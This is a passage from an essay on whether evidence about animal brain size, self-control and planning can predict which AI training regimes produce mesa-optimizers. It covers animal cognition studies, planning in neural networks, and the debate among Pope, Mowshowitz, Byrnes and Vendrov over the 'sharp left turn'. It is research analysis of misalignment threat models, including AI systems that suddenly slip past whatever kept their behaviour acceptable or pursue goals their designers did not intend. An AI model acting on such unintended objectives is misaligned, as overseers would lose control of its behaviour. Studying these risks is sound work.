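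An animal can pass the cylinder task without looking ahead. It has just practised reaching into the ends of an opaque tube, so it can succeed by repeating that habit, as long as the sight of the food does not distract it. Inhibition matters for planning because many plans begin with a move away from the goal. The Sokoban agent, for example, sometimes had to walk round a box that it could have pushed onto a target at once. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues argue in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) that planning needs self-control, which depends on simpler control of movement. If so, the cylinder task tests an ability that planning requires but that many animals that do not plan could also have.

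Waiting for a better reward may have little to do with foresight. Beran describes a comparison of 13 primate species in which waiting times rose with a combined measure of body mass, absolute brain size, life span and home range. Relative brain size and group size did not predict waiting times. One possible reason is that small animals use energy faster for their size, so they can't go as long without food.

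### Whether the tasks measure one ability

If MacLean's two tasks measured the same ability, individuals that did well on one should tend to do well on the other. Species averages on the two tasks did correlate, at 0.53. But *Comparative psychometrics* (Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the results of 192 individuals from 15 species and found that success on the A-not-B task did not predict success on the cylinder task. Animals that passed the A-not-B task did about 18 percent worse on the cylinder task, though this difference could easily be due to chance. A single A-not-B trial is a very noisy measure of an individual's ability, so the reanalysis could have missed a weak link.

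Völter and colleagues point out that species' average scores on two tasks can correlate even if the tasks don't rely on a shared ability. For example, a more motivated species may do better on both.

Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found similar problems in many of them. Great apes scored close to the maximum on both of MacLean's tasks but only 24 percent on a swing-door task, in which pushing the door in front of the food knocks the food out of reach. None of the three monkey species tested on it succeeded. Training also affects scores. New Caledonian crows trained to follow human hand movements did about as well as primates on the A-not-B task, while crows without this training did worse.

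Natural selection can change an ability only if differences in that ability are partly inherited. *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)* tested wild New Zealand robins on detour and reversal-learning tasks. Individual birds performed consistently from year to year, but the study found no sign of a general ability behind both tasks and no evidence that performance was heritable. According to Loyant and colleagues, an earlier study of the same species did not find consistent performance on the cylinder detour task over a year.

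*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) bases its conclusion partly on MacLean's data. In their analysis, A-not-B scores varied with group size and daily travel distance, while cylinder scores varied with the amount of fruit in the diet. Dunbar and Shultz think that the A-not-B task measures the restraint that keeps groups together, and that the cylinder task measures an understanding of cause and effect.

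Dunbar and Shultz treated the day's journey as a social measure because, they argued, long journeys make it harder for a group to stay together. Bouret and colleagues had used it to measure how hard it is to find food. Dunbar and Shultz also did not correct for shared ancestry, because they believed earlier studies had found it made no difference. Yet MacLean and colleagues had reported that closely related species tended to have similar scores. With only 7 to 18 species in each of the main analyses, a few related species could strongly influence the results.

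### Absolute size, relative size and neuron number

MacLean and colleagues suggest that absolute size matters because larger brains have more neurons. The usual argument for relative size is that a large body needs more brain tissue to run it, so only the tissue beyond that is free for other work. Birds are a good test of both ideas because their brains are small but densely packed with neurons.

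Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 25 ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows and compared them with MacLean's animals.

| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
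| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

Ravens did as well as chimpanzees on the transparent-tube task, with brains about a twenty-fifth of the size. The comparison may slightly favor the crows and ravens, since all of them had experience of transparent surfaces. Four of the bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, perhaps because they were still learning what a transparent tube was. Among the ten bird species with data, both absolute and relative brain size predicted success, and absolute size was a slightly better predictor.

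The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid that keeps the cell nuclei intact, then counting the neurons' nuclei in small samples. She and her colleagues found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. An African elephant had about 257 billion, so ranking by total neurons would put elephants far ahead of humans. But nearly all of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. Louis Lefebvre, who studies innovation in birds, similarly told the University of Barcelona that elephants have larger brains than humans but fewer neurons in the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex.

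According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of those neurons is in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for each neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98 and mammals 0.26.

Neuron counts make the ravens' success less surprising but do not fully explain it. Published counts give ravens about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium and rhesus macaques about 1.7 billion in the cortex, yet the macaques did worse on the cylinder task. Bouret and colleagues assumed that a larger brain region has more neurons and therefore performs its function better. Inferring neuron number from size is reasonable for closely related primates but fails between primates and birds. Inferring performance from neuron number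 requires evidence that animals with more neurons in a region perform better at what that region does.

The best evidence of that kind in birds concerns innovation. In a study publicised by the University of Barcelona, researchers counted neurons in more than a hundred species and compared the counts with reports of wild birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in learning and problem-solving, predicted innovation less well. Higher neuron density alone was not linked to more innovation, since the more innovative species tended to have larger brains with lower densities.

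A bird can discover a new food by trying many things, without foresight. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds from 15 species of passerines, the order that includes songbirds. Species that were better at extracting food from puzzles had larger brains and more reported technical innovations. Self-control was unrelated to problem-solving, innovation or brain size. At least in these birds, the kind of self-control test that MacLean and colleagues used across species did not capture the problem-solving skill associated with larger brains.

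### Saving a tool for later

Researchers can test planning more directly by letting an animal choose something it will need later. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool out of a testing room and brought it back an hour later, when they could use it to get food. Some also did this after an overnight delay.

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, two of the researchers who had tested crows with the cylinder, reported similar behaviour in five ravens. The birds first learned that a certain stone opened a box of food. Later, with the box out of sight, they could take one object from a tray. They usually took the stone and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They also chose correctly when the delay was 17 hours, and when the useful object was a token they could exchange for food.

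Critics replied that the stone had already led to food many times, so a raven could have picked it because the stone itself had become attractive, without representing the box or the future. Johan Lind tested this explanation in a 2018 simulation. His simulated animals learned only by association, and objects that led to food gained value of their own. The animals reproduced the main results from both apes and ravens. The hiders that built forts in hide-and-seek could likewise have done so without representing the future.

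A 2019 experiment with New Caledonian crows is harder to explain this way. The birds had to use one tool to get a second, then use the second to get food, and they could not see all the stages from one place. A crow that reacted only to what was in front of it would often have chosen the wrong tool. But the crows had practised parts of the problem beforehand, so they may have followed a chain of learned associations.

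These experiments cover only a few species, usually with ten or fewer animals from each, which is far too few to show whether planning improves with neuron number. The experiments also measure the animals' choices rather than the computation that led to them.

### Parameters, synapses and neurons

A parameter in an artificial neural network is more like a synapse, the connection between two neurons, than a neuron, though people sometimes compare parameter counts with neuron counts. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Most parameters are weights, and each sets the strength of one connection. If each of 1,000 artificial neurons feeds into each of another 1,000, there are 2,000 neurons and a million weights. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, several thousand times the number of parameters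 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

That comparison is also loose, because a network can use the same weight in many places. The Sokoban agent applies the same weights to every square, so it had about 16 times as many artificial neurons and connections on a 40-by-40 board as on a 10-by-10 one, but the same number of parameters. Language models also reuse their weights for every token, and some use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

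A biological neuron also does more computation than an artificial one. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it well.

Even an exact conversion from parameters to synapses would not show what a network can do, because a network has the same number of parameters before and after training. The CoinRun agents that had memorized 100 levels were the same size as those that could handle new levels.

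Parameter counts are also determined differently from brain sizes. A large brain uses so much energy that its size is evidence, however ambiguous, of what selection favoured. A developer sets the number of parameters before training, mostly according to the budget, and training does not change it. Networks evolved with a penalty for each node are an exception. For other networks, a closer counterpart to brain growth is the share of a fixed network that comes to be used for planning during training, such as the share of the Sokoban agent's channels that carried planned paths.

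### Size, depth and computation in artificial networks

Researchers can deliberately vary a network's size, which biologists cannot easily do with brains. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the larger Qwen-3 models planned better. One task gave models the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because the next number is 1. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

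The researchers found a similar pattern when models had to choose between "a" and "an". The smallest models rarely had any active features for the upcoming noun. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer of these features active when they chose wrongly than when they chose correctly. The ability to represent a later word also improved at smaller model sizes than the ability to prepare the text for it.

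These results do not isolate the effect of parameter count. The smallest Qwen-3 model in the study has 28 layers and the largest has 40, so the largest takes more steps to process each token. It also requires more computation to train on the same amount of text.

Size is an even less reliable guide to planning across model families. *Where's the Plan?* looked for places in each model where altering the information about a coming rhyme changed the rhyme. Whether a model had such a place depended on its particular size and architecture, and some models with strong signs of a plan had none.

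Some experiments have separated depth from the number of parameters. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals. In one humanoid task, doubling the network from 4 to 8 layers helped more than making the 4-layer network eight times as wide, even though the widening gave it about 64 times as many weights between most layers. Much deeper networks learned new behaviour, such as climbing over the wall of a maze. The researchers measured what the robots did, so some of the improvement could come from better control of movement rather than better planning.

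*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi and colleagues, 2025) increased computation without adding parameters by running the same few layers several times. On artificial reasoning problems such as adding many numbers, these looped networks did almost as well as networks with the same number of computational steps and several times as many parameters. This suggests that the number of steps can matter more than the number of parameters, although solving such problems does not necessarily involve planning.

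The Sokoban agent provides more direct evidence about planning. With the same parameters and training, it could solve levels with longer corridors when given more computation steps. To test whether this also holds for language models, researchers could train three of them on the same text: a wide, shallow model, a narrow, deep one with the same number of parameters, and a smaller one that runs its layers repeatedly to match the deep model's number of steps. If the number of steps matters most, the deep and looped models should do about equally well on the "a" or "an" task, and the shallow one should do worse.

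## Whether brain-size evidence can predict where mesa-optimizers arise

Suppose biologists agreed that finding food did more to enlarge primate brains than living in groups did. It would be tempting to conclude that training in varied worlds is more likely to produce mesa-optimizers than training against opponents. That inference has four links:

1. Brain size correlates with diet because the difficulty of finding food selected for larger brains.
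2. Animals with larger brains are better at planning.
3. When a pressure leads natural selection to favour planning, it leads gradient descent to favour planning too.
4. The training regime exerts the same pressure as the animals' environment.

An argument from group size to self-play would need the same four links, with rivals and allies in place of food.

### What would break each link

The correlation between diet and brain size could have another cause. Leaf-eaters may have small brains because digesting leaves uses a lot of energy. Large brains may also have evolved before a species took up its present way of life. In addition, the correlations in primates change depending on which brain measure and data set are used.

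Brain size could track eyesight, memory or skilled hands instead of planning. Hardly anyone has tested whether larger-brained species plan better.

Natural selection might favour planning where gradient descent does not. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that one reason could be the indirect route from DNA to the brain, which they call an information funnel. The human genome holds roughly 6 billion bits, or about one bit for every 16,000 synapses in the brain. That is too little to specify every connection, so selection favours compact designs such as a search procedure. Gradient descent has no such funnel, although one might appear if developers used a learning algorithm to design architectures.

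The training regime might also resemble the animals' environment only superficially. In self-play, an agent faces a rival that adapts, but it forms no lasting relationships. Procgen varies the environment but gives an agent no reason to remember where food grows.

Even if all four links held, they would be evidence only of internal planning. A mesa-optimizer also needs an internally represented objective, and brain size is not evidence of one.

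### A calculation with invented numbers

A chain of moderately plausible links can be very weak. Let *H* be the hypothesis that varied worlds favour planning more than opponents that learn do, and let *R* be the reverse. Let *E* be a finding that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *E* has a probability of 0.8 under *H* and 0.2 under *R* if all four links hold. If any link fails, *E* has a probability of 0.5 under both, so it favours neither.

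If *q* is the probability that all four links hold, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid R)} = \frac{0.8q + 0.5(1-q)}{0.2q + 0.5(1-q)} = \frac{0.5 + 0.3q}{0.5 - 0.3q}$$

If *q* = 1, the ratio is 4, and someone who began with even odds should become 80 percent confident in *H*. If each of the four links independently has a 60 percent chance of holding, *q* is 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.13. The ratio then falls to 1.17, and the same person should be only 54 percent confident.

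| Assumption about the links | Chance that all hold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each 50% likely | 6% | 1.08 |
| Each 60% likely | 13% | 1.17 |
| Each 80% likely | 41% | 1.65 |
| Each 90% likely | 66% | 2.30 |
| Both biological links certain, the other two 60% likely | 36% | 1.55 |
| Three certain, one 30% likely | 30% | 1.44 |
| All four hold or fail together, 60% likely | 60% | 2.13 |
| A fifth link added for the objective, each 60% likely | 8% | 1.10 |

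Better animal data would help only modestly. Even if *E* were certain under *H* and impossible under *R* whenever the links held, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.30 with each link 60 percent likely. More primate studies could make the two biological links more secure, but not the two that connect animals to AI training.

The ratio also depends on how likely *E* is when a link fails. If *E* were then still slightly more likely under *H* than under its alternative, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the ratio would be 1.39. If those probabilities were reversed, the ratio would be 0.98, and the finding would count very slightly against *H*. An equally informative experiment on networks might have only one uncertain link, such as whether small networks behave like large ones. If that link were 80 percent likely to hold, the ratio would be 2.85.

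### Pope's objection to arguing from evolution

Many arguments about AI risk appeal to human evolution without using brain-size correlations. Natural selection and gradient descent both make small changes and keep what works, and natural selection is the only outer process known to have produced creatures that can plan a Moon landing. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses the analogy to support his "sharp left turn" scenario, in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once and whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable stops working. Similarly, selection for passing on genes produced people who invented rockets but also contraception, which prevents genes from being passed on.

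Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Culture let humans pass on some of this learning. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

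AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they use most of their computation to train one large network rather than to run an outer search through millions of small ones. Pope writes that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to create an inner learner deliberately, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He mentions a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Other researchers later removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

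Pope also rejects contraception as an example of a trained system going wrong in new surroundings. The brains of people today learned from modern experience from the start, rather than learning in ancient Africa and then moving to the modern world, so he compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) is about sudden gains in ability, but its argument also affects what a brain should be compared with. Byrnes compares the genome to the code for a training run, learning within a lifetime to the training itself, and an adult to the trained network. Evolution then corresponds at most to developers' search for a few good settings, such as the architecture. If so, a correlation between diet and brain size is evidence about when a larger learner's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but predicting mesa-optimizers requires knowing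 what a learner of fixed size will come to do.

Experiments on individual animals would then be more relevant than comparisons between species. Guppies that lived in larger groups became better at reversal learning without a significant change in brain size. Living in a larger group is more like a change in a network's training data. The older analogy, which treats training as evolution and an episode as a lifetime, still suits networks that learn new tasks without changing their parameters, such as the Adaptive Agent in XLand.

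In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that Pope's standard would rule out most historical comparisons, because the mechanism behind a past event rarely applies directly to AI. He also thinks the three conditions are too strict. An inner optimizer could arise without anyone intending it, and it might only need to be better at the relevant tasks, not a billion times more powerful. He then imagines a different history, in which human abilities grew slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone who would find that history reassuring about AI should also treat the real one as evidence.

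In a comment on Mowshowitz's response, Pope replied that culture made the human jump in ability almost certain whether or not optimizers generally tend to produce such jumps, so we can't use the jump to determine whether they do. He recommended building separate causal models of evolution and AI training, and using the evolutionary record to update only the factors they share. For example, more optimization leads to more ability in both. We would therefore expect AI progress to continue along its current trend, but evolution to produce a sudden leap once culture appeared.

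Pope's method is sound, but he seems too sure of the history. Animals may also pass on some of what they learn, as Milton thought monkeys did with their knowledge of food plants. If so, learning was not completely lost between generations before human culture, and nobody knows exactly what changed in humans. If the jump had a probability of 1 with a general tendency and 0.9 without one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.11. Evolution would then be evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but too weak to change anyone's mind much, as Pope says.

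Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but is more worried than Pope about the result. He imagines a designer who gives early humans drives such as a taste for sugar, tests them in ancient Africa and returns 100,000 years later to find ice cream, birth control and video games. The designer's surprise doesn't depend on natural selection, because people created the new conditions themselves. The story is about what an inventive AI might end up pursuing, so it doesn't help predict which training regimes produce planners.

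### Whether gradient descent favours search

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov raises another problem for the link between natural selection and gradient descent. He defines "search" as evaluating several candidates and returning the best. The compression argument from Hubinger and colleagues depends on training favouring programs with short descriptions. Search programs are often short, but they can be extremely slow. Vendrov's extreme case is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. With ten different items, it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

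A network has to produce its answer with a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines one that performs 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. To extend his example, suppose checking one plan takes 50 million of these operations. The network could then check at most 100 plans. With three choices at each move, it could examine every sequence of four moves (81) but not of five (243). A network that used the same computation to apply well-tuned habits might do better.

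Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomized mazes offer few shortcuts, so an agent loses little by searching, and the limited capacity of DNA may have pushed evolution towards search, a pressure that gradient descent does not face. His argument also doesn't rule out goal-directed methods other than search. A thermostat, for example, compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference without considering alternatives.

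He also doubts that search explains human success. In the comments on his post, he favours the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which says that humans did well because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and cooperate on a huge scale. If he is right, the link between brain size and planning is also weaker, since a large brain might serve mainly to learn from others. A commenter objected that people could not have built steam engines from a set of habits without a very long process of trial and error.

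John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that search can take much less computation than checking complete plans one by one. In a maze, for example, a planner can use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose where to look first, even though that distance ignores the walls. It can also divide a long route into shorter ones and plan each one the same way. Vendrov would call such reasoning "not very search-like" if it directly evaluated only a few dozen possibilities, so they disagree partly about what "search" means. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that researchers have clear examples of search algorithms but no good account of the wider class.

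Later findings contradict the broad version of Vendrov's argument. The Sokoban agent plans with only nine layers of computation per move, because it extends many routes at once and can finish them on later moves. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that its weights encode how each move changes an object's position, which is part of a learned model of the game. But Sokoban levels are similar to the randomized mazes that Vendrov made an exception for. The network also reuses the same weights on every square, so training had to find one compact rule for the whole board, a constraint somewhat like the information funnel in DNA.

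*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied agents in ForageWorld, a more naturalistic foraging environment. The agents, which had recurrent networks and no built-in model of the world, returned to places they had visited, explored where they were uncertain, and represented locations relative to their surroundings rather than to themselves. This supports the idea that foraging can encourage sophisticated behaviour, but a good memory could account for much of what these agents did.

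Vendrov was unsure whether AlphaZero's network would search without its built-in search procedure. Researchers later found look-ahead in Leela, a similar chess network, but this doesn't settle the question because Leela learned from the results of searches.

In language models, the amount of computation that planning requires does seem to affect whether it arises. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that whether a model plans on a task depends on the model's capacity and on how complex the task is, how often it comes up and how much it affects the training loss. This suggests that gradient descent produces planning when planning improves performance enough and the network has enough capacity for it.

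Similar training can also produce different mechanisms in different networks. *Where's the Plan?* tested whether models store a planned rhyme at the line break by inserting activity there from a prompt for another rhyme. At the most effective layer, this made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in 63 percent of attempts (95 percent interval, 48 to 78). Changing five attention heads reproduced about 90 percent of the effect. The line-break intervention had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept referring back to the rhyme word itself. All three models had learned to predict text, though from different data and with different architectures. Knowing the broad kind of training pressure was therefore not enough to predict whether or where a model would store a plan.

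### Proof, hypotheses and rankings

How much these problems matter depends on what the animal record is used for. The least demanding use is to prove that an outer optimization process can produce planners. One clear case is enough for that, whether food or rivals enlarged the brain. Byrnes accepts evolution as an existence proof, though not as a guide to what a specific learning algorithm will do. Even Pope draws this kind of conclusion from biology. He infers that more data-efficient architectures must exist, because human brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed.

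But an existence proof doesn't show how likely an outcome is. Only a species that can plan could ask how planning evolved, so humans' ability to plan is poor evidence of how often selection produces planners. As proof that gradient descent can produce planners, the Sokoban agent is more direct than any animal.

A hypothesis drawn from animals needs a mechanism specific enough to build into a training regime and a test that could count against it. The two-by-two experiment with fixed and varied worlds would meet both requirements. The original correlation need not be sound, because a researcher who tests a wrong idea wastes an experiment but does not rely on a false prediction. A likelihood ratio of 1.17 might be reason enough to test one idea before another. Ideas are also easier to test in networks than in animals, whose brains are harder to observe and alter (*Understanding AI from the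 Inside*, 2026).

Ranking training regimes by how likely they are to produce mesa-optimizers requires all four links, evidence about the objective, and a way to compare the strength of different pressures. Even if one unit of ecological pressure promoted planning twice as much as one unit of social pressure, a regime with one unit of ecological pressure would rank below a regime with three units of social pressure. Nobody has a scale for measuring these pressures in both monkeys and neural networks. Anyone making the ranking would also have to assume that the regimes used similar architectures and amounts of computation, or adjust for the differences.

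A wrong ranking could do more harm than a wrong hypothesis, because developers might use the ranking to decide which networks to inspect. If they concluded from primate evidence that social pressure matters most, they might not examine agents that train alone on puzzles, even though researchers have found the clearest internal plans in agents of that kind.
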